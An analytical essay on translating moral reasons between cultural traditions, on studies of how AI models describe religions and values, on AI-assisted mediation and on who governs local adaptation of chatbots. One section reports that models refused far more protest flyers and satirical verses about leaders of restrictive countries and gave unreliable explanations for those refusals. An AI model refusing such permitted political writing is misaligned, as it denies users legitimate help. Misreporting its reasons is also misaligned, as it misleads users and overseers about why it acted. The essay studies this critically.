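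Ess developed the idea partly while helping a committee write ethical guidelines for internet researchers. Norway restricted recording people in public much more tightly than the United States did. The committee saw a shared norm behind both sets of rules, since each depended on what the people being recorded could expect. Ess also cites the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, who interprets informed consent as more relational in Buddhist thought and more individual in Western thought.

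Judging whether a practice is an interpretation of a norm takes practical wisdom (*phronēsis*), which people acquire through experience, and their judgments can be wrong. If Mrs Lin asks her son to decide, his deciding for her is a plausible interpretation of "nobody should impose treatment on a patient", but if he overrules her spoken refusal, he violates the norm. Reasonable people could disagree about cases in between, such as a mother who says nothing because she has always left such matters to her sons.

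The Confucian ethicist Pak-Hang Wong has objected that this kind of pluralism could excuse serious wrongs, tolerate too much and fail to resolve conflicts. Ess concedes much of this. Ess says that practical wisdom can correct its own mistakes, but that pluralism is only one tool among several and people must sometimes take a stand. In those cases Ess starts from human freedom, as Kant did. A Confucian might reasonably ask why Ess doesn't start from the duties of a son instead.

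Aristotle's example also raises a problem that Wong's objections do not cover. Apples and appetites are called healthy only because of their relation to a healthy body, so the word's use for bodies is primary and its other uses depend on it. If the shared norm is "the patient controls what happens to her body", the individual interpretation is primary and family decisions are acceptable only with her permission. If the norm is "those closest to the patient should care for her well", the family interpretation is primary. Ess wants neither culture's interpretation to take priority, but someone has to word the shared norm, and the wording can favour one side.

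### Can traditions create norms together?

Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, argues that ethical values often emerge from encounters between cultures and need not exist beforehand. Through these encounters, cultures jointly create a shared ethics, which Younas compares to a mosaic in which each piece remains distinct but contributes to the whole.

The main evidence comes from a database of more than 100 statements of AI principles by governments, companies, research institutions and international bodies. Younas finds ten recurring themes, including fairness, transparency and human dignity. People may base fairness on equal rights, Confucian harmony or divine justice, and Younas sees their shared interest in it as a sign that cultures are already creating an ethics together.

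This is weak evidence of joint creation. Institutions wrote most of the documents, and institutions do not speak for moral traditions. A shared keyword is also the kind of word-for-word match that failed the test of inference above. Younas also observes that many of the documents cite or echo one another. That may reflect real dialogue, but a company that copied "fairness" from a competitor's list would add just as much to the apparent convergence.

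Better evidence would be a norm that neither side held beforehand and that both could later defend as their own. Aquinas's synthesis of Aristotle and Augustine is a good historical candidate. The hospital practice of asking patients how much they want to know and who should decide comes close, since it differs from both telling every patient everything and letting families decide by default. But it still gives the patient the power to choose, so the two sides have not contributed equally. Younas wants traditions to meet on equal terms, but offers a general orientation rather than a single method.

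### What would moral interoperability require?

Software systems can exchange data because their makers have agreed on a format. Two hospitals can share a prescription if both record the drug, dose and unit in the same way. If one uses grams and the other milligrams, the dose can be converted without loss. Ahmad wants ethical frameworks to be interoperable too, but does not specify a shared format.

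A designer might try to create such a format, with fields for who decides, on what grounds, and what could override the decision. The surgeon's entries might be "the patient", "it is her body" and "loss of capacity". The son's might be "her children", "our duty to her" and "serious harm to her". A reader could compare the two at a glance. But a family that decides through long consultation may have no answer to "who decides". And if the format had a compulsory field for the patient's own preference, every family that used it would have to treat her preference as relevant. The designer could avoid this by providing a single box for people to explain their reasons in their own words. That would exclude nobody, but it would not translate anything, because the recipient would still have to interpret the text.

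A format therefore reintroduces a universal framework to the extent that it translates between traditions. This objection need not be fatal. A hospital may have good reasons to require the patient's preference, but it should defend the requirement as a moral one rather than present it as technical.

A common vocabulary can also leave disagreements unresolved. NATO adopted shared principles for military AI in 2021 to help allies work together, but these do not replace national commitments. A country whose own principles required control over an algorithm could still refuse an ally's system that met every NATO principle.

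The alternative to a shared format is to translate directly between each pair of traditions. Davidson's account suggests that this is possible, since interpreters need a great deal of agreement with the people they interpret, but no neutral third language. However, the number of translators grows quickly. Ten traditions need 90 one-way translators, compared with 20 if they use a shared format, with one into the format and one out of it for each tradition. Building each direct translator requires people who know both traditions well, and for some pairs there may be very few.

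Designers would be tempted to save work by chaining translations, but small losses could add up along the chain. If each step preserved 90% of the inferences and the losses were independent, two steps would preserve 81% and four about 66%. Davidson discussed an argument that such losses could leave English speakers able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians able to translate Plutonian, but nobody able to translate Plutonian into English. He did not think this proved that untranslatable languages exist, because we would have reason to doubt our translation of the Saturnians' claim to be translating.

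A translation chain that always passes through English would also make English the shared format. The son's duty to his mother might become "the patient's preference for family involvement" in English, and that phrase would then be translated into Arabic. A Muslim family used to *shura* would not learn that the son had claimed a duty.

Pairwise translation doesn't need a universal moral vocabulary, but it still relies on some universal standards. If MacIntyre is right that each side has its own standards, people from both sides should judge whether a translation is good. Applying the same three tests to every pair would itself be a common framework, though a thin one, since the tests do not settle whether the mother or her children should decide. Using them also assumes that ordinary adherents can judge an account of their tradition. Adherents of a tradition that leaves such questions to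 trained scholars might dispute this.

The most defensible version of moral interoperability would show the original reason next to its translation and mark where the two lead to different conclusions. Mrs Lin's son would see the surgeon's reason, its closest equivalent in terms of family duty, and a note that the hospital would give the same reason for a patient with no children. The surgeon would see that the son was claiming a duty to his mother, not a right to make her decision. Either of them could correct the system's account of his own view before the other relied on it.

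## How well do AI models translate and mediate between traditions?

To let Mrs Lin's son and her surgeon check each other's reasons, a system would first have to describe both outlooks accurately. It would also have to judge new cases as adherents of each outlook would, for instance if the patient were the son's 30-year-old brother. Then it would have to translate each man's reason into terms the other could weigh. If they still disagreed, it might try moral mediation, which means helping them reach an arrangement both could accept. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

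### Describing a tradition

Recent studies of how chatbots present religions measure tone and frequency more than accuracy. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, May 2026) told 20 models that a lifelong member of one religion felt drawn to another, and asked for their thoughts. The prompts covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious positions, including atheism and agnosticism. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). The models tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

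Every model treated joining and leaving a tradition unevenly. On average, the models supported joining Catholicism, Sikhism or the Bahá'í faith more than leaving them, and did the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it.

Uneven advice may still be accurate. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and the psychological cost of leaving, and its reply received a score of 1. A current member might call that reply prejudiced and a former member might call it fair, but the score would be the same. Israelsen and colleagues accept that religions differ in how much commitment they demand and how open they are to newcomers, which could justify different advice. A model that told everyone "that sounds wonderful" would be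 even-handed but would give users no information about any religion.

The scoring also involved a religious judgement, because religions disagree about whether a person can belong to two of them. Gemini often suggested that users could add a new faith to their old one. Human raters thought this encouraged conversion, while GPT-5.4 tended to treat it as discouraging conversion because the user kept the old beliefs.

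Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested whether models mention religion when people ask about matters such as forgiveness or a failing marriage. Across 27 models, only about 8% of answers did, even counting meditation as a religious practice. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, the typical response was that religion would "maybe" come up.

The 8% figure makes the models look more silent on religion than they are. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest gap between survey respondents' expectations and the models' answers. They had also asked respondents what they would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, and people may expect something else from a chatbot. One answer that the paper presents as silent on religion recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper also contradicts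 itself on whether models mention religion more or less than usual in answers about grief. The better evidence comes from all 343 questions, where the models' mentions of religion correlated only weakly with people's expectations (r = 0.257).

Neither study asked adherents whether a model had described their religion correctly. In *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026), Raza Merchant, who built a chatbot for Shia Muslims, says general models have plenty of information about Islam but often lack the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. Merchant has a product to promote, but the complaint is plausible. Shia scholars from different schools could test it by marking a model's answers for errors and for omitted disputes, which Merchant's chatbot is supposed to point out. In the same article, the sociologist Christopher Helland asks whether a group that trains a model on its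 religion also shapes how users interpret that religion.

### Describing reasons with Western categories

Another way to describe a moral outlook is to say which ethical theory it resembles. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (May 2026), Aijaz, Goel and colleagues published 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 theories, and trained a classifier that labelled 88.89% of its test cases correctly. Most of the cases came from online forums, and the researchers used DeepSeek to write more where they found too few. The classifier also gives each case weights for consequentialism (judging by outcomes), deontology (duties and rules) and virtue ethics (character), which add up to 1.

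These three headings come from Western philosophy. Aijaz and colleagues classify Confucian ethics under virtue ethics and divine command theory under deontology, and they don't include Ubuntu. Their example of a case that fits more than one heading is withholding information, which someone might justify by the harm it avoids, by an institution's rules or by care for a vulnerable person. Mrs Lin's son would partly accept the third justification, but it leaves out his belief that he owes this to her as her son. If the classifier weighted his reason as 0.7 virtue and 0.3 duty, the surgeon would learn how it compares with Western theories, but not that it wouldn't apply if the patient were a stranger.

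### Judging as adherents would

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, translated two English moral benchmarks into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. One has 148 cases of rule-breaking, and the other has more than 130,000 scenarios. They tested seven fairly small open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Phi-4, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The models generally did best in English and worst in Hindi and Urdu, where they also more often failed to answer in the required format.

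The correct answers were those of the original English benchmarks, so a low score in Urdu could mean either that the model understood Urdu badly or that it judged the case as Urdu speakers would. For example, if the benchmark's answer were that a man may break a promise to his father to attend a friend's wedding, and most Urdu speakers disagreed, a model that agreed with them would lose a mark. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that without answers from native speakers it is hard to say which judgements are correct.

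The models' explanations relied more on duty and divine command in Hindi and Urdu, and more on outcomes and social agreement in English and Spanish. But another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the explanations, so the pattern may partly reflect that model's stereotypes.

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, April 2026) uses human answers from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Survey respondents rated how far acts such as divorce, euthanasia and bribery can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers put each question ten times to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in the languages that each country's interviewers had used.

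The model's answers matched public opinion most closely in English-speaking and Western European countries. They condemned bribery and tax evasion almost uniformly, and more severely than most populations do. On divorce, abortion and homosexuality, they stayed near the range typical of Western countries, so they were further from public opinion elsewhere. Western and non-Western countries therefore differed less in the model's answers than in the surveys.

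OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but greater general ability may not solve the problem. In 2026, advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini still fitted Japanese and Nigerian values poorly.

Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for its own answer in each country's local language, not for what people there think, so the study shows that language alone does not make the model adopt local values. The model might do better if a user asked it directly to judge as a devout Egyptian Muslim would. Even then, matching a national average would not be the same as understanding a tradition, because Egypt's average includes Christians, as well as Muslims who disagree with one another.

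*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to judging from another person's point of view. In its benchmark, MCLASH, a model reads about a difficult situation and a person's values, then judges whether that person would find an action acceptable. In one case, a fire chief let off-duty firefighters keep wood from trees they had cut down. The person judging the case values ethical conduct in public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer on whether to punish the chief is "ambiguous", but Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, answered "yes".

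MCLASH has 1,852 situations in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. Lee and colleagues had a model adapt the English cases to each culture instead of translating them directly, and native speakers then corrected the results. For example, an American story about Amazon could become a Korean one about Naver.

In Lee and colleagues' method, MET, the model first chooses the relevant considerations from a list of 37, such as rights or care for others, and then reasons from them in the user's language. Averaged over three benchmarks, this prompting helped Qwen3-4B slightly but made Qwen3-8B slightly worse and Gemma3-4B clearly worse. The researchers then trained each model on its own correct answers to practice cases. After training, all three models improved, scoring between 63 and 65 out of 100 on MCLASH, an average gain of 3.7 points.

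In a small sample, the trained model also used more of the considerations it had chosen, rising from 52% to 61% in English but only from 32% to 37% in Chinese. Sometimes it mentioned more considerations without weighing them against each other, and weighing them is the hard part of a case like the fire chief's.

Because each description states the person's values, a model can score well on MCLASH even if it has learned little about Korean or Malay morality. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test for an AI surrogate that has a record of one patient's values. It is a weaker test of whether a model can identify what a tradition requires without being told.

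### Changing the language and changing the tradition

All three studies change the language in order to change the culture, which Lee and colleagues call a proxy. The proxy is rough because Spanish speakers include Catholics, Pentecostals and atheists, and a Muslim family may speak Urdu, Turkish or English. Vicario and colleagues compared one set of Spanish answers with every Spanish-speaking country. If people in one country rated divorce 8 and people in another rated it 5, the same answer could not match both.

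The training results for MCLASH also suggest that language and culture have separate effects. Training Qwen3-4B on Korean improved its Hindi score by 2.1 points, and training it on Hindi did the same for Korean. The two cultures are not especially close, but both languages put the verb at the end of the sentence. China and Korea share a Confucian history, yet training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4.

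Lee and colleagues nevertheless see cultural patterns in the considerations that helped in each language. Contractarianism, which derives duties from agreements, helped in both Chinese and Korean, and they connect this to mutual obligations in Confucian thought. The connection is weak, because a Confucian son has duties to his mother that he never agreed to.

A better test would vary language and tradition separately. Suppose a tester gives a model Mrs Lin's case 100 times in each of four versions and counts how often it says that her son should decide:

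| The model answers as | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who puts patient autonomy first | 10 | 20 |
| Someone who reasons from family roles | 70 | 80 |

Changing the tradition adds 60 answers, as it should. Changing the language adds 10 in each row. This is probably an error, because the son's duty to his mother does not depend on the language he explains it in. A tester who compared only the top left cell with the bottom right one would see a difference of 70 and attribute all of it to culture.

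### Mediating a dispute

The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The 5,734 participants all lived in the United Kingdom and discussed British policy questions, usually in groups of five. One question was whether to lower the voting age to 16.

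Each participant first wrote a private opinion. One model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show. Participants ranked those statements and criticised the winner, and the system revised it. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind built in 2022.

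Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by training one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offering a bonus for successful statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and their statements were shorter, averaging 105 words against the machine's 126. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers accounted for differences in length.

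Groups also became less divided. In one set, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Simply reading other members' opinions did not have this effect. But groups also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than who writes the statement. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, opinions moved on some issues, including asylum, but not on Brexit.

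Much stronger models have appeared since, but they may not mediate better without special training. Tessler and colleagues found that their system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they had given instructions but no special training.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection, Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with genuine deliberation. The surgeon and the son would both endorse "we all want the best for Mrs Lin", and a system that maximised endorsement might choose that sentence because it leaves out their disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that common ground could also mean a clear statement of what a group agrees and disagrees about, such as "We agree that nobody should lie to Mrs Lin if she asks directly. We disagree about whether to tell her before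 she asks." This might win less support, but they would know what to discuss next.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, applied similar methods during a war. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 peacebuilders took part in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own dialogue, and then all three held a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. An algorithm looked for statements with support across the divisions, partly by ranking each statement by its approval in the group that liked it least. A statement with 95%, 90% and 70% approval in the three groups scored 70%, so a large group could not outvote a small one.

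Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then combined the best statements into clearer ones, and local experts and representatives of each side reviewed the results. Participants voted on them without AI involvement. Every final statement had at least 84% support in each group, and the five demands addressed to world leaders had at least 90%. The highest-ranked demand was for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages.

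This trial is more relevant to moral traditions because the participants came from different national groups and spoke different languages. However, they were all peacebuilders, and the project, which Konya and colleagues call a case study, had no comparison group to show what the AI contributed. High approval also does not show that participants understood one another's reasons. The project listed "equality" as a value that all three groups shared. The Israeli Jews had written of equal rights regardless of origin, while the Palestinian citizens of Israel had written of "justice, equality and liberation for all", so the shared label leaves out "liberation".

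The project's best example of moral translation came from people rather than from a model. One of the Israeli group's red lines was any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the results, some worried that this red line would stop anyone discussing why the attack had happened. The reviewers agreed to distinguish a justification, which claims that the attack was right, from an explanation, which says what caused it. Participants could then say "I won't justify this, but an explanation is...", and each side knew what the speaker was claiming.

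A mediator also has to judge when to speak. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes a September experiment on disputes between buyers and sellers. One model rates the need to intervene from one to ten, and if the score is above seven, a larger model writes a message. The mediators' instructions list personal attacks and hostile language among the reasons to step in. A mediator that watched only for anger would miss the problem if the surgeon and the son stayed polite but used the word "decide" in two different senses.

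### Can AI agents stand in for the parties?

A designer might want to rehearse a mediation with AI agents before involving real families. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*. They repeated an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer with language models in place of the students. In the original, groups of five had to agree on a principle for distributing income before learning their own place in the distribution. The researchers also varied whether the models were Chinese or American and which language the agents' personas were written in.

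| Groups | Highest average income with a guaranteed minimum | Highest income for the worst-off | Another principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human students (34) | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| AI agents, main comparison (33) | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese models (33) | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| American models (33) | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| English personas (34) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin personas (34) | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
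| Spanish personas (34) | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

In the main comparison, the agents favoured the same principle as the students and reached agreement more often, though with so few groups the difference in agreement could be partly chance. The effects of model and language are harder to attribute to chance. Chinese models chose to maximise the income of the worst-off in 14 of 33 groups, compared with 4 of 33 for American models. Agents with Spanish personas failed to agree almost four times as often as those with English personas.

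These differences do not show that Chinese people favour the worst-off or that Spanish speakers are hard to reconcile, since no Chinese or Spanish-speaking people took part. The original students came from Poland, Canada and the United States. A hospital that used AI agents to rehearse family disputes might therefore get a different answer if it changed supplier, and would learn little about the families.

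### Translating a reason

Translating a reason into another tradition's terms is the least tested of the four tasks. *GroupEnvoy* (April 2026) comes fairly close to testing it, using a conversational agent that draws on one group's recorded discussions to present that group's views during another group's discussion. The researchers compared the agent with a text for people to read. The agent's users did not improve significantly more than the readers, although the estimated effects on anxiety about the other group and on seeing its perspective were medium to large. A larger study might confirm these effects.

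But people can feel less anxious about a group while misunderstanding its reasons. An agent might even reduce their anxiety by making those reasons sound more familiar than they are, as the surgeon would if he told the son that autonomy meant honouring his mother's wishes. *GroupEnvoy* warns that such agents must avoid flattering their users, and that people should still do some of the work of imagining the other perspective.

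A small test by Konya and colleagues offers a better way to test this. They generated statements in Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic with differently worded versions of their system. Native speakers, without knowing which version had produced which statements, chose the set that best reflected the content, culture and language of the originals. The speakers always preferred the version whose instructions and examples were in their own language. The test compared one AI system with another and involved summaries within a single group, but the same blind method would work for moral translation.

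### An experiment on moral translation

In the missing experiment, adherents of two traditions would judge translations of their own reasons without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Researchers could begin with 20 people who put patient autonomy first and 20 who reason from Confucian family roles. They should choose participants by how they explain a few practice cases rather than by nationality, and include English and Mandarin speakers in both groups.

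Each author would write an explanation of at most 150 words for a decision in a case like Mrs Lin's. The authors would then answer four yes-or-no questions about variations of the case, such as whether they would say the same if the patient were 30 or had no children. They should do this before seeing any translation, because a fluent translation might change their minds.

Readers from the other tradition would try to predict those answers. Each reader would get one of four things:

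| What the reader gets | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Only the name of the author's tradition | How far a stereotype gets the reader |
| The author's words, in the reader's language | How far ordinary translation gets the reader |
| A moral translation by someone who knows both traditions | What a skilled person can achieve |
| A moral translation by a current AI model | Whether the model does as well |

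Asking readers to predict the answers is a better test than asking whether they understood, because smooth writing can make people overconfident. If readers were right 65% of the time with only the tradition's name and 66% with the model's translation, the translation would have added almost nothing. Readers should not lose marks for disagreeing with the author.

The people who wrote the original reasons would also judge the translations. Each would see the human version, the model's version and a third with a deliberate mistake, such as a duty turned into a right, and say how well each expressed their reason. Anyone who accepted the flawed version would not be a reliable judge of the other two. The human and AI versions should have the same length limit and layout, since the Habermas Machine's statements were longer than those written by people. The judges should also guess who wrote each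 version, because the test is not really blind if they can usually tell.

Eighty readers would be enough if each read ten different reasons. That would give five readers for each version of each reason and 800 predictions for each row of the table. If readers were right 75% of the time with human translations and 65% with the model's, about 330 independent predictions for each type of translation would usually be enough to detect the difference. The study needs more than 330 because predictions by the same reader, or about the same reason, tend to be right or wrong together. The researchers should also use several human translators so that the result does not depend on one person's skill.

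Evaluations should report how well a model translates in each direction. A model may have been trained on far more text about autonomy than about filial duty, and may translate a surgeon's appeal to autonomy well but a son's appeal to filial duty badly. A hospital could then use the model to explain the surgeon's reason to the son, but would need a person to explain the son's reason to the surgeon.

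## Who decides how far local adaptation may go?

Even a system that translated every moral reason accurately would need limits on which local values it could act on. The companies that build the most popular chatbots currently set those limits for them. OpenAI's February policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), describes how the company adapts its models for particular countries. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods, and is exploring pilots elsewhere.

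The policy sets a floor of requirements that no local adaptation may override. In every country, OpenAI rules out using its models for severe harms such as persecution and mass surveillance, or for "targeted or scaled exclusion". In products it offers directly to consumers, localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, it must state in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. For example, a student in a country that bans insults to the monarchy might ask about a past king's failures and not get the criticism, but would know to look for it elsewhere.

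The rule is clearer about facts than about values. Depending on the country, a chatbot could advise that an elderly woman should learn she has cancer from a doctor or from her son. This changes the substance of the advice without necessarily changing any fact. Much of what Ahmad wants to localise, including consent procedures, is of this kind.

The stricter promises also cover fewer systems than they seem to. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, encouraged but did not require outside developers and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them. A bank that built a loan adviser on OpenAI's model could therefore omit information without telling its customers. The Estonian pilot may fall outside the promises too, because it is part of ChatGPT Edu, which educational institutions administer. The 2025 version also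 exempted legal compliance from its limit on localisation, so a government could get around the limit by passing a law.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also reports a new default on following relevant social norms. This default may make the models adapt more readily to local customs, but a community whose members disagree has more than one set of norms. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

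Anthropic relies more on its models' judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons. Beyond these, it mostly asks Claude to weigh competing values, act in ways that people from many traditions could accept, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. This approach suits unfamiliar cases but makes it harder for outsiders to predict what the model will adapt. The constitution also tells Claude not to help businesses discriminate illegally against users, but this protects users only from discrimination that local law prohibits.

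Communities have little formal power over either document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that staff from several departments approve them. OpenAI collects feedback from the public but doesn't give it a vote.

### Restrictions that reach other countries

A local restriction can also affect people elsewhere without any company announcing it. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online speech, tested ten models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom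 and the United States). The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied.

When the researchers asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of requests about the others. A version of Claude Sonnet refused all five requests for a flyer against the king of Thailand but wrote all five against King Charles. Some of its refusals included the claim that it did not criticise any head of state. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers or limericks.

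The study shows a difference in how the models behaved but not its cause. The companies may have restricted the models deliberately, the models may have picked up the pattern from their training data, or safety training may have made them cautious about putting protesters in danger. Local law cannot be the whole explanation, because Taiwan protects free speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate. The researchers tested the underlying models rather than the chatbot apps most people use.

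The models' opinions raise a related problem. When they gave a yes-or-no answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting if the government was restrictive, and they often mentioned legal risk and safety. This may be sensible advice for a student in Bangkok, but the risks there are not a reason for someone in Sydney to avoid protesting.

Social media companies sometimes block a post only in the country whose law forbids it. An AI company could similarly put a legal restriction in a local layer and leave the shared model unchanged. It would also need to record which restriction it had applied, because the Oversight Board found that models gave confident but unreliable explanations for their refusals. OpenAI's promise to disclose omissions would be of little use if the model had to guess the reason for them.

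### A universal floor under local values

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposes a more systematic way to limit local adaptation. Normative moral pluralism holds that several conflicting moral positions can be acceptable in the same case, but that some positions are unacceptable everywhere. An AI system based on this view would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a language model on philosophical works about ethics, leaving out those that defend relativism.
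2. They show it cases in which a reasonable principle leads to an indefensible result. Maximising welfare, for example, could justify killing a patient for organs. The model learns to recognise similar failures in new cases.
3. A community adds values from its traditions, religious texts or professional codes, and says which matter most. The floor filters out any that conflict with it.
4. The model studies the community's moral choices to learn how much weight people give to each consideration.
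5. In a new case, the model weighs the arguments that remain. Each argument counts for something, but none wins automatically.

Under this design, a country could put merit before equality, and people in a high-crime area could accept less privacy in return for safety. Neither could decide that undocumented immigrants have no basic rights.

Yaacov's sketch leaves open which books would define the floor and whose judgements would train the local layer, though these choices would determine much of what the system did. The floor is also more demanding than it first appears, because Yaacov would rule out refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million. Some religious believers and followers of Kant hold that killing an innocent person is always wrong. A developer who built that rule into the floor would be taking a side in a dispute that divides Western philosophers too.

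### Governance without moral agreement

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that laws, customs and institutions hold societies together by managing disagreement, as when opposing parties in a legislature follow the same procedures. They drop an assumption common in work on AI ethics, that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity.

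Their "appropriateness framework" has four principles:

- **Contextual grounding:** a system should know where it is operating, who is involved and which customs apply.
- **Community customisation:** communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within the constraints of the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation:** a system should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
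- **Polycentric governance:** users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each have authority over some decisions.

This framework also has a minimum standard, because the company that supplies the underlying model would still maintain basic safety guardrails. But Leibo and colleagues would defend that standard as something people need in order to live together, rather than as a universal moral truth.

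Spreading authority in this way limits the damage from any one mistake. If the makers of a single universal floor are prejudiced or careless, their errors affect everyone who uses the system. With several authorities, a person treated badly by one may be able to appeal to another.

### A town that wants to disadvantage a minority

Suppose a savings cooperative in a town with a religious minority uses AI to score loan applications. Its members vote to require 75 points from minority applicants and 60 from everyone else. They say the minority does not repay, although the cooperative's records show both groups repay equally often.

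Yaacov's floor would forbid this rule, since Yaacov gives discrimination against religious minorities as an example of an unacceptable local preference. The members might say they are only being loyal to their own people. The system would allow loyalty as a value, but its training on failed principles should help it detect when loyalty becomes an excuse for exclusion.

The answer is less certain under the appropriateness framework. Community customisation favours the members, but a national regulator could overrule them. If the state also discriminates against the minority, the last safeguard is the company that supplied the model. Leibo and colleagues list upholding established hierarchies, including caste, among the ways cultures understand fairness, though they do not endorse caste. But their main reason for limiting local norms is to prevent conflict from destabilising society, and a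 small, frightened minority may cause no conflict.

They could reply that they want to stop any group from becoming too dominant, and that the minority is a community too and could set the rules for its own cooperative. But that cooperative would probably have less money to lend, and its members would still be unable to borrow from the larger one on equal terms.

Suppose the members drop the higher threshold and instead give ten points to anyone with a reference from a town elder. The elders all belong to the majority and mostly recommend people they know. Among applicants who would repay, 90 of 120 in the majority get loans (75%), compared with 9 of 30 in the minority (30%). The rule violates equal opportunity even though it never mentions religion. Trust in elders is a legitimate local value, so Yaacov's system might allow the rule. An auditor who compared the two rates would be more likely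 to catch it.

A floor that only required equal rates would forbid the rule about elders, but it would also forbid quotas like India's for Dalits. To distinguish the rule from the quotas, someone has to consider why a rule exists and whom it has excluded in the past.

| Proposed rule | Normative moral pluralism | Appropriateness framework |
|---|---|---|
| A higher threshold for the minority | Forbids it | Depends on the regulator and the model's supplier |
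| Ten points for an elder's reference | Forbids it only if the system recognises the effect | Allows it unless another authority checks the results |
| A third of loans reserved for the minority | Probably allows it | Allows it if the regulator does |

The two designs could work together. A local rule might need approval from the cooperative, the regulator and the model's supplier, each of which would apply the floor. If each missed 30% of discriminatory rules, and their mistakes were independent, 2.7% would get past all three. But if each also wrongly blocked 10% of fair rules, about 27% of fair rules would be rejected. A regulator may also share the town's prejudices, in which case three approvals would protect the minority less well than this calculation suggests.

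### Does local adaptation lead to relativism?

Moral relativism, in its simplest form, holds that an act is right if the local culture approves of it. Someone who believed this could not object to the cooperative's first rule, since most of the town voted for it. Yaacov rejects relativism for this reason. Relativism also doesn't support tolerance, because it implies that a culture that approves of imposing its values on others is right to do so.

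Leibo and colleagues also deny that they are relativists. They compare their framework to a quilt, which needs strong stitching whatever the patterns on its patches, and argue that some ways of managing disagreement work better than others in any society. This is a reasonable defence of procedures, but it does not explain what is wrong with a stable society that treats some of its members badly.

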